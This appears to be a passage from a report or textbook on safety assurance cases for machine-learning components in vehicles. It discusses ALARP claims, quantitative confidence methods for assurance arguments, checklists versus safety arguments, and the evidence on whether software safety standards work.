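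The assurance case needs to show both that the component meets its safety limit and that the developers have done everything practicable to reduce the risk. If the limit is one missed pedestrian in 1,000 and the best available detector misses one in 200, the detector is not safe enough, even if the developers have done everything practicable. If it misses only one in 2,000 and a cheap change would halve that rate, the detector meets the limit, but the developers should still make the change.

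The division also makes it easier to decide where evidence belongs. The choice of network, the label checks and the search for better training settings support the ALARP claim, but they cannot show that the detector meets the limit. That requires a test on unseen data. The division helps with measures such as neuron coverage, for which nobody can justify a particular threshold. Under the ALARP claim, the developers can keep adding tests until further tests bring little improvement, and record why they stopped.

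Stating the confidence level also lets readers see how many more test cases greater certainty requires. For an error-rate limit of 1%, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.99% increases the required number of error-free cases from 299 to 917.

The limit may come from the performance of human drivers, from a comparable system already in use, or from a small permitted increase in the overall death rate. These methods can give very different limits, so including the criterion in the argument does not settle which limit is right. The ALARP claim is also open to challenge, because little is known about how much safety each measure adds. An assessor can at least see both problems at the top of the argument.

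### Calculating confidence across an argument

A safety case may contain hundreds of claims, each with some remaining doubt. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, calculate how these doubts combine. They use Subjective Logic, in which an opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it, they usually set

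b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

Eighteen successful checks and no failures give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1. Suppose this is the engineers' opinion of the test report that supports G2, the claim that long-lasting false detections are rare. If the report is sound, their belief in G2 is 0.95 and their uncertainty is 0.05. If it is not, they treat G2 as false. Combining these gives a belief in G2 of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, and an uncertainty of about 0.14.

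The method also covers claims that depend on several others. In Herd and colleagues' example, the top claim depends on two lower claims both being true. One has a belief of 0.82 and an uncertainty of 0.18. The other has a belief of 0.85, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.10. The top claim then has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. An engineer can see from these values that the main problem is missing evidence rather than contrary evidence, which they could not see from a single probability.

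However, the result depends on how many steps a team divides the argument into. Even with perfect evidence, belief in the top claim in this example reaches only 0.86, because each step loses 5%. In a chain of ten such steps, it would fall to about 0.60 (0.95¹⁰). A team could raise its score by merging steps, but this would make its reasoning harder to check.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend their earlier method for general use because it had a similar problem. Their new method uses different formulas depending on why a claim has several subclaims. If two independent kinds of evidence support the same claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts. For example, confidence of 95% from testing and 90% from another analysis leaves a doubt of 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this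 by their confidence that the two sources are diverse and independent. If that is 90%, the result is about 89.5%.

This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, although a second source of evidence should not make the claim less credible. Where independence is in doubt, their alternative formula would be more sensible, since it takes the higher of the two values, here 95%. The choice matters most when confidence is low. Two sources at 49% each could give a combined confidence anywhere from 49%, if they address the same concerns, to 98%, if they address different ones. Herd and colleagues also assume independence in several calculations, but acknowledge that different metrics often rely on the same dataset or model.

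A more basic objection is that a confidence score can hide a serious problem and can depend on how hazards are counted. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve earlier techniques and found counterexamples to nine. In one, a system has 21 hazards. When the evidence about one of them changes from good to bad, the score for the whole system falls only from 0.801 to 0.765. A competent engineer would investigate the hazard at once, but the score still looks acceptable. Counting 19 of the other hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence, lowers the score to 0.079.

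They also found no trustworthy source for the numbers analysts must enter, and few of the techniques had a clear rule for using the result. If a method gives 80% confidence in the detector, nobody knows whether that is enough to release it.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their calculation comes last. Engineers first check that the argument is logically sound and look for defeaters, so bad evidence about one hazard should stop the assessment before anyone calculates a score. These checks are a better safeguard than the formula. With 21 equally weighted hazards, bad evidence about one would also lower their weighted average by only about 0.04. They can give more serious hazards larger weights, but someone has to choose those weights.

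They accept that numbers can mislead, and cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on quantitative risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the seals. Words can mislead too, as when decision-makers interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

Effort is another barrier to using these methods. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that assessing an argument with about 350 elements would take 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method. The estimate comes from a model, not from timing engineers at work, and assumes that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes on average. These judgements account for 11 of the 13 hours in the fastest method. Five minutes may be enough to check that someone approved a document, but not to decide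 whether 1,000 recorded drives are representative of driving in a city. If each judgement took an hour, assessing the same argument would take more than 130 hours.

These calculations can help a team find the weakest part of an argument or see how much the argument depends on an assumption. They are a poor basis for deciding whether to release a car, or for comparing two suppliers who each chose their own inputs.

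### Checklists and arguments

The disagreement about how far to rely on prescribed requirements is older than machine learning. Graydon and Holloway recount that in the 1970s, a British committee on safety at work found that prescribing specific measures had not made workplaces safe. People complied without thinking and missed other ways to reduce risk, and the rules were often outdated when they took effect. Britain therefore began to require operators to assess their own risks and justify their controls in a safety case.

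Hawkins, Habli and colleagues at the University of York later compared the two approaches on the software for an aircraft's wheel brakes. They concluded that both have a role, and that an argument is valuable even under a prescriptive standard because it explains how the evidence supports safety. A prescriptive standard is better at passing on lessons from earlier projects and making different teams do the same basic work, while an argument is better at dealing with the hazards of a particular product, especially a new kind of product.

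Mapping the clauses of a standard to claims keeps some of the advantages of prescription. An omission shows up as an empty row, as it would with EASA's objectives, whereas with an argument written from scratch the assessor has to notice the missing claim unprompted. A carmaker choosing between two detectors can also compare what each supplier provided for Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800, even if their arguments are structured differently.

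A common checklist also makes an assessment depend less on who carries it out. It gives the assessor some power, because a supplier that needs a certificate cannot easily dismiss an unmet requirement as a difference of opinion. Graydon and Holloway observe that even a vague standard can improve safety in this way, provided the assessors can recognise an unsafe system. Assessing an argument is harder than assessing against a checklist, and two researchers at the NASA workshop proposed investigating whether assessors have the necessary skills and education.

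The drawback of a checklist is that a team with two weeks left before an assessment will probably spend them filling in the 15 empty rows, even if the most dangerous weakness is in a row that already has an entry. Mapping can also influence which claims a team writes. If a clause calls for complete data, the easiest claim to write is "the dataset is complete with respect to its requirements", and the team can make it true by choosing undemanding requirements. SMIRK's developers came close to this when they took their pedestrian population from the simulator's catalogue. No clause contains the claim that the detector finds wheelchair users at dusk, so a team that starts from the clauses may never write it.

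Developers can reduce this risk by first writing the safety argument, for example with argument patterns, then mapping the clauses to the argument's claims and investigating any clause without a match.

### Do safety standards work?

All of this assumes that following a standard makes software safer. Graydon and Holloway are not convinced by the evidence people often cite for this, which is the excellent safety record of aviation software. Careful developers may both follow the standard and build safe software, so their care could explain the record. In many applications, serious accidents are too rare for a reliable comparison, and assessors differ in how strictly they apply the standard. A standard that worked for simpler systems may also work less well for more autonomous ones, which is a particular concern for trained models.

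They conclude that little is known about whether software safety standards work, or even what "work" means. A standard might reduce uncertainty about how software behaves, prevent particular mistakes, make developers more competent, or give certifiers a way to demand improvements. Several participants at the workshop thought the best teams would build acceptably safe software without any standard. If so, a study of those teams would find little benefit even if the standard greatly improved other teams' work.

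Researchers also have to decide whether to study the text of a standard, the way people apply it, or a common "recipe" of techniques for complying with it. Graydon and Holloway describe four strategies:

| Strategy | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the overall effect | Compare the dangerous defects found in service in software built to different standards | Other differences between the industries may explain the result |
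| Assess the parts | Test how well a required technique finds errors | Techniques may work differently in combination |
| Test a necessary condition | Find out whether assessors interpret a requirement in the same way | A good result does not show that the standard works |
| Look at past problems | Check whether a new requirement reduces missed deadlines | New kinds of failure may appear |

The data could come from historical records, surveys or experiments with people. Companies are reluctant to release records of defects, and surveys measure what people believe about a technique, not how well it works. Experiments can show cause and effect, but few professionals would volunteer enough time to write a full safety argument. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could collect and anonymise company data.

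Evidence about the links themselves is even scarcer. Certification auditors who examined a conformance argument found that it helped them understand the evidence, but understanding it better does not necessarily change a decision. Neither SMIRK nor the stop-sign case involved releasing a real vehicle. No known assessor study or incident investigation shows that better links between a standard and a safety case changed a safety decision. Companies and regulators may have examples in their confidential records.
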